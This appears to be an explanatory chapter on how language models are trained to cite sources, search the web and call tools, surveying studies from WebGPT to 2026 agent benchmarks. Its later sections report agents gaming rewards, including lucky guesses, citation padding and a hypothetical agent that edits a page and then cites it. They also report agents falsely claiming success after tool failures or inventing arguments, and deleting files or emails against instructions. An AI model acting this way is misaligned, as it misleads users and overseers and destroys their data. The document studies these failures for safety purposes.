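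WebGPT's 75% on the same test suggests that requiring citations need not produce this result. Its raters scored the trustworthiness of references, while GopherCite accepted pages from anywhere, and some of the human demonstrations it learned from avoided answering the question directly. But the two projects used different models and different raters, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most. Menick and colleagues doubt that a list of approved sources would solve the problem, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every subject.

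### Cherry-picked evidence

A model rewarded for convincing raters may learn to pick evidence they find convincing, whether or not it is representative. It could cite a study showing that a supplement works and leave out several that failed to reproduce the result. The quotation would be exact, the study would be real, and a rater who followed the instructions would mark the claim as supported. GopherCite's reward model could not detect this either, because the researchers deliberately gave it the quotation that the raters saw but not the rest of the document.

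Nakano and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. They see early signs of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question, and they expect it to get worse as models become more capable and questions more subjective. A strong model trained on thousands of ratings could become good at picking misleading evidence, which a weak model does only by accident.

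Both teams suggest debate as a remedy. One model presents evidence for a claim, another looks for evidence against it, and a person judges after seeing both. In the supplement example, the second model would earn its reward by finding the failed studies. Debate could also help with claims that no page states outright. The judge could accept the claim about presidents if an opponent rewarded for finding a counterexample could not find one.

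In 2022 debate was a proposal that neither team had tested. It would also undo some of the benefit of citation, because a rater who sees opposing quotations has to weigh them against each other, which is closer to the difficult judgment about truth that citation was meant to avoid. Menick and colleagues expect debate to be of limited help where society disagrees, since an opponent can show that a claim is disputed but cannot settle the dispute.

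### Citing sources in conversation

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google model that learned to cite sources by training on worked examples, without a reward model. Crowdworkers checked factual claims in the model's conversational replies with a search tool, rewrote the replies to match what they found, and added web addresses. The model then learned to revise its own drafts in the same way. In one conversation, it drafted a reply saying that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Joan Miró, though he was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. It searched for the two names, found nothing to support the claim, and replaced the claim with a sourced remark about her training in Japanese flower arrangement.

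Known sources supported 73.2% of the LaMDA replies that made claims about the world, and 65% of the replies that needed a web address included one. An address alone is less useful to a rater than a quotation, because the rater still has to find the relevant passage on the page.

DeepMind's Sparrow extended GopherCite's method to conversation, where the model must also decide whether a reply needs evidence. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) had raters choose among four possible replies, two written with a search result and two without. From these choices alone, Sparrow learned to match the raters' view of when evidence was needed about 90% of the time. When it gave evidence for a factual reply, raters found the reply plausible and supported in 78% of cases, up from 61% for an untrained version that always searched.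 The researchers also fact-checked 100 conversations and judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. The raters in those conversations were not trying to get wrong answers from it, and Glaese and colleagues say it is easy to find questions it gets wrong.

### Learning to search by trial and error

By 2026, search agents commonly learned through reinforcement learning with live search, using tools that resemble WebGPT's commands. The agents in *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), for example, can search, open a page and find a keyword on it. The first examples that agents imitate now tend to come from a stronger model instead of people. Zhang and colleagues used 832 examples from the open model GLM-4.6, then had their agents practice on 2,234 questions with short answers that software could check.

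A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent tries the same question several times, and each attempt receives a reward. The software then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The loss covers only the text the model wrote and excludes the web pages it read, because the aim is to improve its searches and reasoning rather than teach it to reproduce those pages.

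Wen, Dong and Dou (2026), in *SmartSearch*, give the usual reward for such agents:

reward = correctness of the final answer + λ · correctness of the format

Here λ sets how much the format counts. The formula does not depend on sources. Suppose an agent tries a question eight times and gets it right twice, once by following the evidence and once by a lucky guess. Ignoring format, both correct attempts receive a reward of 1 and an advantage of about 1.7, so training encourages the guess as strongly as the research.

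Wen and colleagues add a reward for good search queries. For example, a query for the birth date of Kevin McCarthy finds the American politician when the question is about an actor of the same name, and adding the word "actor" corrects the result. The reward improves the search but still doesn't require the agent to show its evidence.

### Rewards that include the sources

Zhang and colleagues make the reward depend on sources again. Their training questions contain several clues, and a language model splits each question into separate statements before training begins. If a question asks where an actor who appeared in two particular films was born, the statements might cover each film and the birthplace. A statement counts only if the agent names the people or things involved, the pages it cites support the statement, and the statement connects to the final answer through other supported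 statements. Another language model does the judging, as human raters did for WebGPT. When the researchers checked 164 of its judgments about support by hand, 95% were correct.

The share of statements that pass, scaled so that the best attempt in the group gets 1, then enters the reward:

reward = 0.7 · correct + 0.3 · correct · evidence score

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, however good its citations, while a correct answer gets 0.7 without evidence and up to 1 with it. In the example with eight attempts, the well-researched answer would now have an advantage of about 2.1 and the lucky guess about 1.3. The guess's advantage is still positive because most of the other attempts failed. It turns negative only once the agent answers the question correctly most of the time, so this reward does more to improve citations on questions the agent can already solve.

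The researchers compared three versions of a 30-billion-parameter model on questions that all three could solve. Each question had about ten statements.

| Training | Pages cited | Statements supported | Supported and connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Then rewarded for correct answers | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Then rewarded for correct answers and evidence | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

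Rewarding only the answer made the agent's evidence worse than it had been before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent had learned to settle on an answer from the last few clues without checking the others. The third version did best in this table, as expected, since it had trained on much the same measure. It was also more accurate on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, where it answered 24.8% of questions correctly when given plenty of room to work, compared with 18.9% for the version rewarded only for answers.

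Agents can exploit a reward for citations too. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 web addresses per answer, because an agent could otherwise raise its score by citing everything it finds. When they dropped the requirement that statements connect to the answer, agents learned to find people or things that matched single clues but were unrelated to the answer. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes another trick, in which a model copies retrieved text word for word so that its citations match perfectly.

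DR Tulu writes long reports, which have no single correct answer to check, so its reward comes from a list of criteria for each question. A judge model marks how well the report meets each one, with 0, 0.5 or 1, and the software combines the marks:

score = Σ (weight · mark) / Σ positive weights

Criteria for bad habits have negative weights. During training, another model reads several of the agent's reports on the same question, along with everything the agent found while writing them, and adds new criteria to the list. These can reward a useful discovery or penalize a trick such as copying. This may partly answer the cherry-picking objection, since a report can lose marks for leaving out evidence that turned up in another attempt. Shao and colleagues did not design it for that purpose, however.

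The model also received a separate reward for citations that support the claims beside them. The researchers split a training run in two and continued one branch with this reward and the other without it. Overall performance was about the same, and they conclude that the criteria account for most of the improvement. Before the split, the model had already learned to cite from about 16,000 examples written by GPT-5, so the result does not mean that a model would learn to cite without being taught. The other open research agents that Shao and colleagues tested, which had been trained mainly on questions with short answers, gave no citations.

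Other 2026 projects use different standards to reward citations. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases 60% of its citation reward on support and 40% on correct formatting. Its instructions to the judge define a statement as "fully supported" if the source backs most of the information in it, so a sentence with one wrong date could still earn full marks. *MCite-RL* (2026) trains a model to cite part of an image, and computes the reward by dividing the area shared by the cited and correct regions by the total area they cover. A model that marks a region twice as large as necessary scores 0.5, which discourages it from citing the whole page.

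*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the scientific paper that belongs with a given sentence. The model has to choose a paper it has retrieved from a scholarly database, which rules out invented references. It is rewarded for choosing the paper that the sentence's author cited. Nobody checks whether that paper supports the sentence, so if the author cited the wrong one, the model is rewarded only for choosing the same wrong paper.

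All of these are research projects, and the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may use different rewards.

### Search during pretraining

Models usually learn to search only after a first stage of training on ordinary text. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, moved search into that first stage. They trained a small model to find places in ordinary documents where a search would help, such as just before a name or a date, and to write a query using only the text up to that point. Software ran the query on a collection of 134 million web documents and inserted the result into the training text. The new model then learned to predict both the queries and the rest of the original document, but not the search results:

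loss = − Σ log p(token | everything before it), summed over all tokens except those in search results

The search results often contain the next fact in the document, so the model can predict it by reading them and has less need to memorize it. With search available to both, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or beat a conventionally trained 3.3-billion-parameter model on factual questions. The advantage shrank but did not disappear when both kinds of model were trained further on examples of searching. It also shrank as the models grew, and these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the advantage may not carry over to the largest ones.

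The training objective teaches the model to rely on whatever the search returns, and does not reward it for citing sources or choosing good ones. After further training, the search-trained models were more likely than the conventional ones to follow a passage that contradicted an established fact. This helps when the passage reports a change since the model's training, such as a new president, but does harm when the passage is wrong.

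## Teaching a model to use external tools

Besides search, a model can call tools that do arithmetic, run code, look up a customer's account, send email or delete files. Researchers worked out many of the basic methods in 2023, and at first they tested only whether tools helped models complete more tasks. Later work shows that tools remove only some kinds of error, and that a mistaken call can cause damage that text alone can't.

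### From request to result

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's assistant for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The developer has already placed a description of a balance tool in the model's input, with the tool's name, purpose and parameters (the values it needs, here an account number). The model writes a call containing the tool's name and the account number in an agreed format. The harness, the program that runs the model, recognizes the call, pauses the model and passes the account number to the bank's software. It then adds the result to the model's input, and the model either answers the customer or makes another call.

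The model only writes text. The harness carries out each call, so it can check or block the call before running it. But a badly designed harness causes errors of its own. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 older models in a harness that ended the session as soon as a model wrote a final answer, even if the same text contained a call that the harness had not yet run. Models often wrote both at once, so the answer gave a predicted result instead of one that a tool had returned. Depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of runs reported a result without any call. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with an interface designed for tool calls.

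### Toolformer

WebGPT learned to use its browser from human demonstrations, whereas Meta's Toolformer learned mostly from its own attempts. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) designed Toolformer this way to avoid the cost of human examples, and because they suspected that the tool calls people find useful might not be the ones that help a model. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search engine and a question-answering system.

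They showed GPT-J a few examples of text with calls inserted, then had it add calls to ordinary web pages. GPT-J assigned each point in a page a probability that a call would start there, and software kept the most likely points and had GPT-J write several calls for each. After running all the calls, the software kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. It measured this with a loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually follow:

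loss = − Σ weight · log p(token | everything before it)

The sum covers only the next five tokens, with weights that fall from 0.33 to 0.07, so a result has to help almost immediately. The software calculated the loss with no call, with the call but no result, and with both. It kept a call if

min(loss with no call, loss with the call alone) − loss with the call and its result ≥ threshold

Suppose the smaller of the first two losses is 3.0, the loss with the result is 1.8 and the threshold is 1.0. The difference is 1.2, so the software keeps the call. The result has raised the typical probability the model gives each of the next words from about 5% to 17%. If the result had lowered the loss only to 2.3, the difference would be 0.7 and the software would discard the call. The rule includes the loss with the call alone because the wording of a question can make the next words easier to predict,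 and the rule should not attribute that improvement to the result.

One web page contained the words "The Nile has an approximate length of". The question-answering tool returned 6,853 km, which matched the figure that came next on the page, and the loss fell by 2.08. On a page about catching a "fast train to success", a Wikipedia search returned a passage about a song called "Fast Train". The passage was irrelevant but lowered the loss by 0.92, just short of a threshold of 1.0. A third page included the statement that 85 patients (23%) had gone to hospital, and GPT-J used the calculator to divide 85 by 23. The answer, 3.70, was correct but meaningless, and the loss rose slightly.

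The rule tests whether a tool's result agrees with the page, not whether the result is true. If a page gives the wrong length for the Nile, the rule will probably keep a call that returns the same wrong length and discard one that returns the correct length.

Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the pages with the remaining calls in place. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the trained model with calls blocked and with calls allowed, alongside the percentage from GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger.

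| Test | Toolformer, calls blocked | Toolformer, calls allowed | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a factual statement (T-REx) | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Arithmetic word problems (MAWPS) | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| Date calculations (Dateset) | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| Real Google queries (Natural Questions) | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |

Schick and colleagues think Toolformer fell behind GPT-3 on the Google queries because its search engine often returned poor matches and the model could not rephrase a query. Toolformer also could not use one tool's result as input to another, because the software had generated each training call separately. The method was inefficient for some tools, and more than a million documents produced only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

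The study measured capability, not safety. It tested whether answers were right and found that training had not made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. None of the five tools could change anything outside the model.

### HuggingGPT

Toolformer made at most one call per question in these tests. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, describe a system that plans several calls and runs them in order. It uses ChatGPT, with instructions and examples but no further training, to direct specialized models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. In one example, a user supplies a photograph and asks for a new image with the same pose and different content, and then for a spoken description of it. The system handles the request in four stages:

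1. ChatGPT writes a plan as a list of tasks, each with a number, its inputs and the numbers of any tasks that must finish first. Here it lists six, including detecting the pose, generating the image and producing the speech.
2. For each task, software finds the models of the right type and ranks them by number of downloads. ChatGPT reads the descriptions of the most popular ones and picks one.
3. The software runs the chosen models. If a task needs the output of an earlier one, the plan contains a placeholder, which the software replaces with the actual file. Tasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time.
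4. ChatGPT reads the plan and all the results and writes the reply.

Human experts judged the system on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as the controller, 91% of the plans and 94% of the model choices passed, but the system resolved only 63% of the requests. With Vicuna-13b, a small open model, it resolved 16%. On 46 difficult requests for which experts had written the correct plans, even GPT-4 got only 41% of the step-by-step plans right.

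These scores also measure capability. "Success" means that the user's request was resolved, and none of the scores measures whether a reply was harmful or whether a chosen model was safe to run. Shen and colleagues treat downloads as a rough sign of quality as well as popularity, but a popular model can still be unsuited to the task.

### ToolLLM

HuggingGPT depended on a strong commercial model. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) set out to teach an open model to use thousands of online services. Programs use these services through application programming interfaces (APIs), which define what a request must contain and what comes back. The researchers collected 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and removed those that were broken or unreliable. The remaining 16,464 covered subjects such as weather, sport and shopping.

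ChatGPT generated nearly all the training data. The researchers gave it the documentation for a few related APIs and asked it to invent requests that would need them. They discarded requests that relied on APIs ChatGPT had made up, which left almost 200,000. ChatGPT then tried to fulfill the requests by making real API calls, and the successful attempts became 126,486 training examples.

ChatGPT often failed with the usual method of making a tool call, reading the result and choosing the next call. An early mistake could send it into a loop of similar bad calls. Qin and colleagues therefore had it search a tree of possible calls. When a series of attempts looked hopeless, the model could return to an earlier point and try something different. This raised the share of requests that ChatGPT completed from 35.3% to 63.8%. Repeating the usual method until it had used as many resources as the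 tree search reached only 44.5%, so the gain did not come just from extra attempts.

Returning to an earlier point restores the text that the model was reading but does not undo its tool calls. This makes no difference if the model only looked up a weather forecast, but it matters if the model placed an order or sent a message in the branch it abandoned.

The descriptions of all 16,464 APIs are too long to fit in the model's input, so the researchers trained a retriever to choose the most relevant APIs for each request by comparing vectors, as document search does. The retriever scored 84.9 out of 100 for how well it ranked its top five results, while keyword search with BM25 scored 17.0. The trained model, ToolLLaMA, completed 66.7% of requests when given the APIs each request was written from, and 67.3% when given the retriever's top five. The retriever sometimes found a better API than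 the original. With the same tree search, ChatGPT completed 64.8% of requests and GPT-4 completed 71.1%.

ToolEval, an automatic evaluator, also used ChatGPT to judge whether each attempt fulfilled the request within a limited number of calls, and which of two attempts was better. Its verdicts matched human judgments 87.1% of the time on the first question and 80.3% on the second. However, the scores were hard to reproduce because both the live APIs and the evaluator were unstable. *StableToolBench* (2024) made results more stable by replacing the live APIs with stored responses and a GPT-4 simulation of an API server.

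Qin and colleagues did not measure safety either. They counted a request as completed even if the calls had unwanted effects. Testing on simulated services is safer, but it reveals only the side effects that the simulation includes.

### Reinforcement learning and standard connectors

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, traces the growth of tool use from Toolformer's five tools to the thousands of APIs in ToolLLM's dataset. Developers now often follow imitation training with reinforcement learning, as Zhang and colleagues did with their search agents. Reinforcement learning suits any task whose result software can check. A coding agent, for example, can attempt a repair many times and receive a reward whenever the program passes its tests. If the reward depends only on the tests, an agent that passes them after deleting a file it should have left alone still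 receives the full reward.

Connecting tools to models has also become easier. When ToolLLM was published, each service had its own interface, and changes to these interfaces often broke the tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is a standard way to connect them. A program called a server offers a set of tools. The host, the application containing the model, gets the tools' descriptions from the server and passes them to the model. A company can write one server for its calendar and use it with any assistant that supports the protocol. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) tests agents on real tools, including ones that work directly with local files. It connects them through MCP because the protocol is more stable than the separate interfaces of earlier tests.

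An agent connected in this way may first encounter a tool when a user needs it. It then has to rely on the tool's description, which recent measurements show models don't always do.

### Errors that a tool removes

A model with a calculator, a clock and a code interpreter doesn't have to guess sums, dates or program output, as long as it makes the right tool call and copies the result correctly. In Toolformer, the calendar accounted for the whole improvement on date questions. A coding agent can run its program to find out whether the program crashes.

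The model still has to choose the right tool call. Toolformer used the calculator on 97.9% of the arithmetic problems in its tests and still answered more than half of them wrong. These errors probably came mostly from asking for the wrong calculation or from problems that needed more than one call. Even a perfect calculator can't detect a meaningless calculation, such as dividing 85 patients by 23% of something.

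### Wrong tools and invented arguments

Models sometimes call a tool that is irrelevant or doesn't exist. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens when a familiar tool is renamed. Each request came with a list of tools, exactly one of which was correct. In some versions, an equivalent tool with another name replaced the original. In others, the description and the names of the arguments (the values supplied in a call) changed too. The table gives error rates in percent for four recent models. The last column also counts calls with wrong arguments.

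| Model | Original tool | Equivalent tool, new name | New name, description and argument names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9 | 19.6 | 28.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9 | 26.7 | 34.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6 | 25.6 | 33.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6 | 31.4 | 39.1 |

The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have caught some of these mistakes. They trace the errors to the models' habit of favoring certain tool names. When they removed the tool list and asked six open models ten times for a tool call, the most common tool name appeared in 61% to 78% of the answers on average. When the list included a differently named tool, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose wrongly on 18% of the requests with the weakest habits and 79% of those with the strongest. When the list included the expected tool, the rate was about 5% in both groups.

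Five existing methods for reducing tool errors made this problem worse. They lowered error rates on the tools developers had tuned them for, but raised error rates on most of the altered versions because they strengthened the same habits. Qi and colleagues propose a different method, which uses a model's internal activity to detect when a habit conflicts with the tool list, then makes the model give more weight to the tool descriptions. This lowered the average error rate across versions by 23.6 percentage points. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through an API could not add it.

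A model can also choose the right tool but invent an argument for it. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent that analyzed data from a simulated factory. A user asked about defects at the station where parts are bonded, and the agent made up a plausible identifier for the station. The database had no records under that identifier. The agent took the empty result to mean that there had been no failures and reported that quality was excellent. In a test with 72 calls, the model, Qwen3-32B, made up 43% of the identifiers.

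Invented arguments do less harm when they produce an error message. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent and found that 43.9% contained at least one call that relied on something that did not exist, such as a missing file or software module. Such calls made up 9,595 of the 120,801 total. They were more common in failed runs but also appeared in 32.3% of successful ones. When the agent recovered, it typically took three more steps.

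Software can catch many of these errors before the call runs, for example by looking up whether a file exists. Shan and colleagues built a checker that does this in about 1.5 milliseconds without using a language model. 94% of its alarms were correct, and agents that received its warnings corrected at least 95% of the faulty calls. A similar check could have rejected the factory agent's identifier, since the list of real stations was available. It would not catch an argument that is valid but wrong, such as the name of another city.

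Gurram tested that case by changing one argument in the first call of a task, for instance from London to Manchester. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% across 1,085 matched pairs of runs. Where every call, including the altered one, ran without an error, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The returned data belonged to the wrong city or patient, but it was rare for an agent to notice this and repeat the call correctly. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

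The same study shows why published tool-use scores can be misleading. One common scoring method checks whether an answer shares words with a reference text, and it gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.4%. The model scored 5.6% on the same runs when Gurram checked the calls, the arguments and the values in the answer. It usually called no tools and invented its answers, which still shared words with the reference text because they mentioned the right city or event.

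### Misreported results

After calling a tool correctly, a model still has to report the result. Sethi and colleagues tested this step by making every call fail. In the bank example, the tool might return an error, or report success but give a string of symbols instead of the balance. An honest reply would be that the balance was unreadable. The researchers counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a balance anyway or refused for an invented reason, such as a policy against discussing accounts.

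Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest replies in 14.1% of cases. It gave none when the tool reported an error. The rate was 45.3% when the tool reported success but had blacked out the value, and 23.3% when the value was corrupted. The model could report a failure that the tool flagged, but often missed one it had to notice itself. The same problem occurred in the factory, where the database treated an empty result as a success.

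*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this for ordinary requests when a failure is plain to see. Across six models shown a clearly visible tool failure, 22.8% of replies still claimed success, with rates of 34% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25% for GPT-5.6 Terra. But many of the requests pressured the model, either by demanding a choice between fixed options or by asking it to hide the failure. Among the three models in the main study, 85% of replies to forced-choice requests falsely claimed success, while almost no replies to neutral requests did.

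Two studies found that models are more honest about failed tool calls when they have to state what happened before answering. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to declare whether retrieval had succeeded or failed, and the rate of dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Zhu and colleagues required separate fields for the status, the evidence, the limitation and the next step, which reduced false claims of success from 22.8% to 0.8%. Telling the models to be open about failures, without requiring these fields, reduced false claims to 9.3%. Zhu and colleagues tested only failed calls, so they couldn't measure how often the format would make a model report a failure when the tool had worked.

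### Tools that read and tools that act

Some tools only read information, such as an account balance, while others take actions, such as transferring money. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of MCP tools, calls a tool destructive if some call to it can permanently delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The same mistake has different consequences with each type of tool. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) points out that a system that only writes text can give a poor answer if it misunderstands a request, while an agent can delete records or send messages in the user's name.

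An agent that takes actions can change the evidence people use to check it, for instance by editing a Wikipedia article and then citing it. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model could learn this even if no human demonstrator had done it. If a model that could fill in forms happened to do this during reinforcement learning, and raters approved of the resulting answer, training would probably reinforce the behavior. Checking the citation more carefully would not expose the trick, because the raters would see a real page that supported the claim.

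Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from WebGPT itself very low because it had so few commands, but they accepted that a capable enough system might find ways around such limits. They concluded that developers should require stronger evidence of safety before giving more capable models access to the web, even during training. They suggested tripwire tests, which give a model a chance to misbehave and alert the developers if it does.

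### Accidental damage

ToolEmu, an early project, tested the safety of agents, with a language model as the judge. Gurram reports that its developers compared this judge with human evaluators. By 2026 there were also many reports of real damage.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes user reports of agents damaging or exposing files with no attacker involved. Agents deleted files in 39% of the reports, in some cases erasing whole drives. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the agent's project to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. Among reports that made clear whether users could recover their data, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. Where it was known when users noticed the damage, most noticed at once, but 10% noticed only later. People are more likely to report serious damage than minor damage, so these figures describe only the reported accidents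 and don't measure how often agents cause accidents.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines nine incidents. In one, the agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta's superintelligence lab, who had told it to wait for approval. The director said the agent lost the instruction when it summarized its conversation history to save space. In another, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder's location wrong and deleted the user's home directory. An invented argument like this would have produced a harmless error message in a tool that only reads data, but here it destroyed data.

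The type of tool also affects what people can find out later about an agent's actions. If an agent deletes an email with a dedicated tool, the log can record which email it deleted and whether the user agreed. If it uses a general command line, the log may show only that it ran a command.

Asking the user to confirm destructive calls would prevent some of these accidents, but some tools run without confirmation. *When Neither Side Confirms* reports that 13 of 19 code repositories had at least one destructive tool that ran without human confirmation if the host could not pass the question on to the user. Limiting an agent's permissions adds protection, and it matters even more when someone is trying to mislead the agent.

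Some harmful actions look innocent even to a careful reader of the request. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on tasks where an agent can see the danger only by combining two harmless facts from different places. An email might mention a guest's nut allergy, and a restaurant's website might list nuts among the ingredients of a dish the user has asked the agent to order. The study finds that agents can know about the danger and go ahead anyway. Asking the user to confirm the order would not help unless the agent also mentioned the allergy.

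## Getting the model to search when it should and to use what it finds

A model with a good search tool can still give an answer that isn't based on a search. It may not search at all, may look at the list of results and answer without opening a page, or may open the right page and still repeat what it learned in training. Models also search for things nobody knows, then give an answer because the search returned something.

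### Whether to search

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) wrote 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, such as who currently runs a company that has replaced its chief executive. The questions contained words like "currently", and a simple Google query put the right answer in the top one or two results. Each model could search up to twice, but the prompt did not encourage it to.

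GPT-5-mini searched on 87.5% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91.0%, GPT-5 on 92.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 93.9%. The models got every question wrong when they didn't search. GPT-5-mini skipped the search on 36 questions, which make up about two fifths of its errors. Skipped searches account for about a fifth of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors.

Searching did not guarantee a correct answer either, and overall accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 71.4%. Annotators reviewed a sample of the wrong answers that followed a search. Poor queries and poor sources each accounted for roughly 40% to 50% of them, and in most of the rest the model found good evidence but failed to use it. On one question from a companion set, a model had to identify who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. It searched for "OKF CEO", without the year, and named a later chief executive.

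Kale also tested a program that sent every question to Google, instead of letting the model decide when to search, and gave the model a summary of the top two results. This worked better than built-in search for all four models, though some of the gain may come from using a different search engine.

The need to search is less clear in real requests than in questions containing the word "currently". In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 messages from real users. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web in response to 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash to 584, Grok-4.3 to 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 825. Developers' instructions explain only part of such differences. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times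 as many as GPT-5.3-chat made.

To test whether the searches helped, Amani and colleagues had each model answer the same messages again with search switched off. Language-model judges rated the answers' factual accuracy on a scale up to 5. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's average from 2.81 to 3.50, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 3.41 to 3.29. The judges came within a point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time, so this small drop may mean little, but Claude's 825 searches did not visibly improve its accuracy. GPT-5.3-chat seems to have chosen well when to search, since its answers scored 3.97 when it chose not to.

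Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured how many searches models could do without. They took questions that a model had handled correctly and removed its searches one at a time, starting with the last, to find the smallest number that still led to a correct response. Six models made 0.62 searches per question on average when 0.36 would have been enough. The researchers also calculated what each correct response costs:

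tokens per correct response = Σ (tokens written + 0.25 · tokens read + 500 · searches) / number of correct responses

The constants reflect typical prices. If a model writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches once, the question costs 200 + 500 + 500 = 1,200. Without search, o4-mini handled 57.4% of questions correctly, at a cost of about 700 tokens per correct response. With up to three searches, it handled 60.9% correctly at a cost of 4,700 per correct response. With up to 19, it handled 60.1% correctly at a cost of 9,100.

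Penalizing every search would save money but would also discourage the searches that Kale found models were failing to make. *SAAS* (2026) describes a more selective training method, which tracks what the model can do as training proceeds and penalizes a search only if the model could have answered from memory or already had enough evidence.

### How far to read

A search tool usually returns a list of pages, each with a title and a short extract called a snippet. The model can answer from the snippets or open a page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) studied this choice with 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff any of the models' developers had reported. The facts included athletes' clubs, company revenues, deaths and warnings on drug labels. Each had an outdated value that a model might remember and a current one that it would have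 to look up.

The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with OpenAI's own web search. They then ran a controlled test in which Luna and six setups of open models received the same ten saved search results for each fact. The results always included a page with the current value, so a failed search could not explain a wrong answer.

From memory, the models correctly judged whether a statement was accurate 46% to 58% of the time, and search added 27 to 42 percentage points in the controlled test. But the models differed greatly in how often they searched without opening any page, from 2.6% of searches for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b. Luna answered from snippets alone in 53.6% of cases with OpenAI's search but in 9.9% with the researchers' tools, so the software around a model also seems to affect how much it reads.

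Across the controlled test, 6.4% of answers based on snippets alone were outdated, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Citations to pages that contradicted the attached claim were also more common, at 6.4% against 2.3%. Reading may not explain the whole difference, because the figures combine all seven setups, and the setup that read least used qwen3-8b, the smallest and least accurate model.

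The gap was widest in sport, where 20.2% of the open models' snippet-only answers were outdated, partly because a model that read only snippets often saw both the athlete's old club and the new one. At least one snippet named the new club for 72% of the athletes, and at least one named the old club for 70%. The problem with drug labels was that the snippets contained the new wording for only 8% of them.

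Readers who open the source will usually catch an outdated answer. When the researchers asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers.

Sometimes the source a model cites is as outdated as its answer. Walters and colleagues told Luna that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, which included Chriss's name and was restricted to PayPal's main website. It received 18 results, opened none, and replied that he was, citing an old article on the company's site. But PayPal (2026) had announced on 3 February that Enrique Lores would become chief executive on 1 March.

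Opening a recent page about PayPal's leadership would have corrected the mistake, but the query made such a page harder to find. A search for Chriss by name favors pages from his time in the job. The restricted search would also have missed PayPal's announcement, which is on a newsroom site with a different address. A better query would have been "who runs PayPal," which doesn't suggest an answer.

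Making a model read more doesn't necessarily help. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested an agent labeled GPT-5.6 Luna on 540 questions that each describe one scientific paper. With keyword searches, the right paper appeared in the results for 476 questions, but the agent looked inside it for only 191 and answered 133 correctly. In about half the cases where the paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent still never looked inside it.

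The researchers then added a rule that made the agent look inside at least one unread paper after each search before it could search again or answer. The agent made 27% more reading calls, yet it reached the right paper on only 199 questions and again answered 133 correctly, gaining 60 correct answers and losing 60 others. Each condition ran only once, so chance may explain much of this change. The rule forced 1,720 extra calls, but only 22 went to the right paper, so the agent clearly needed to get better at choosing what to read.

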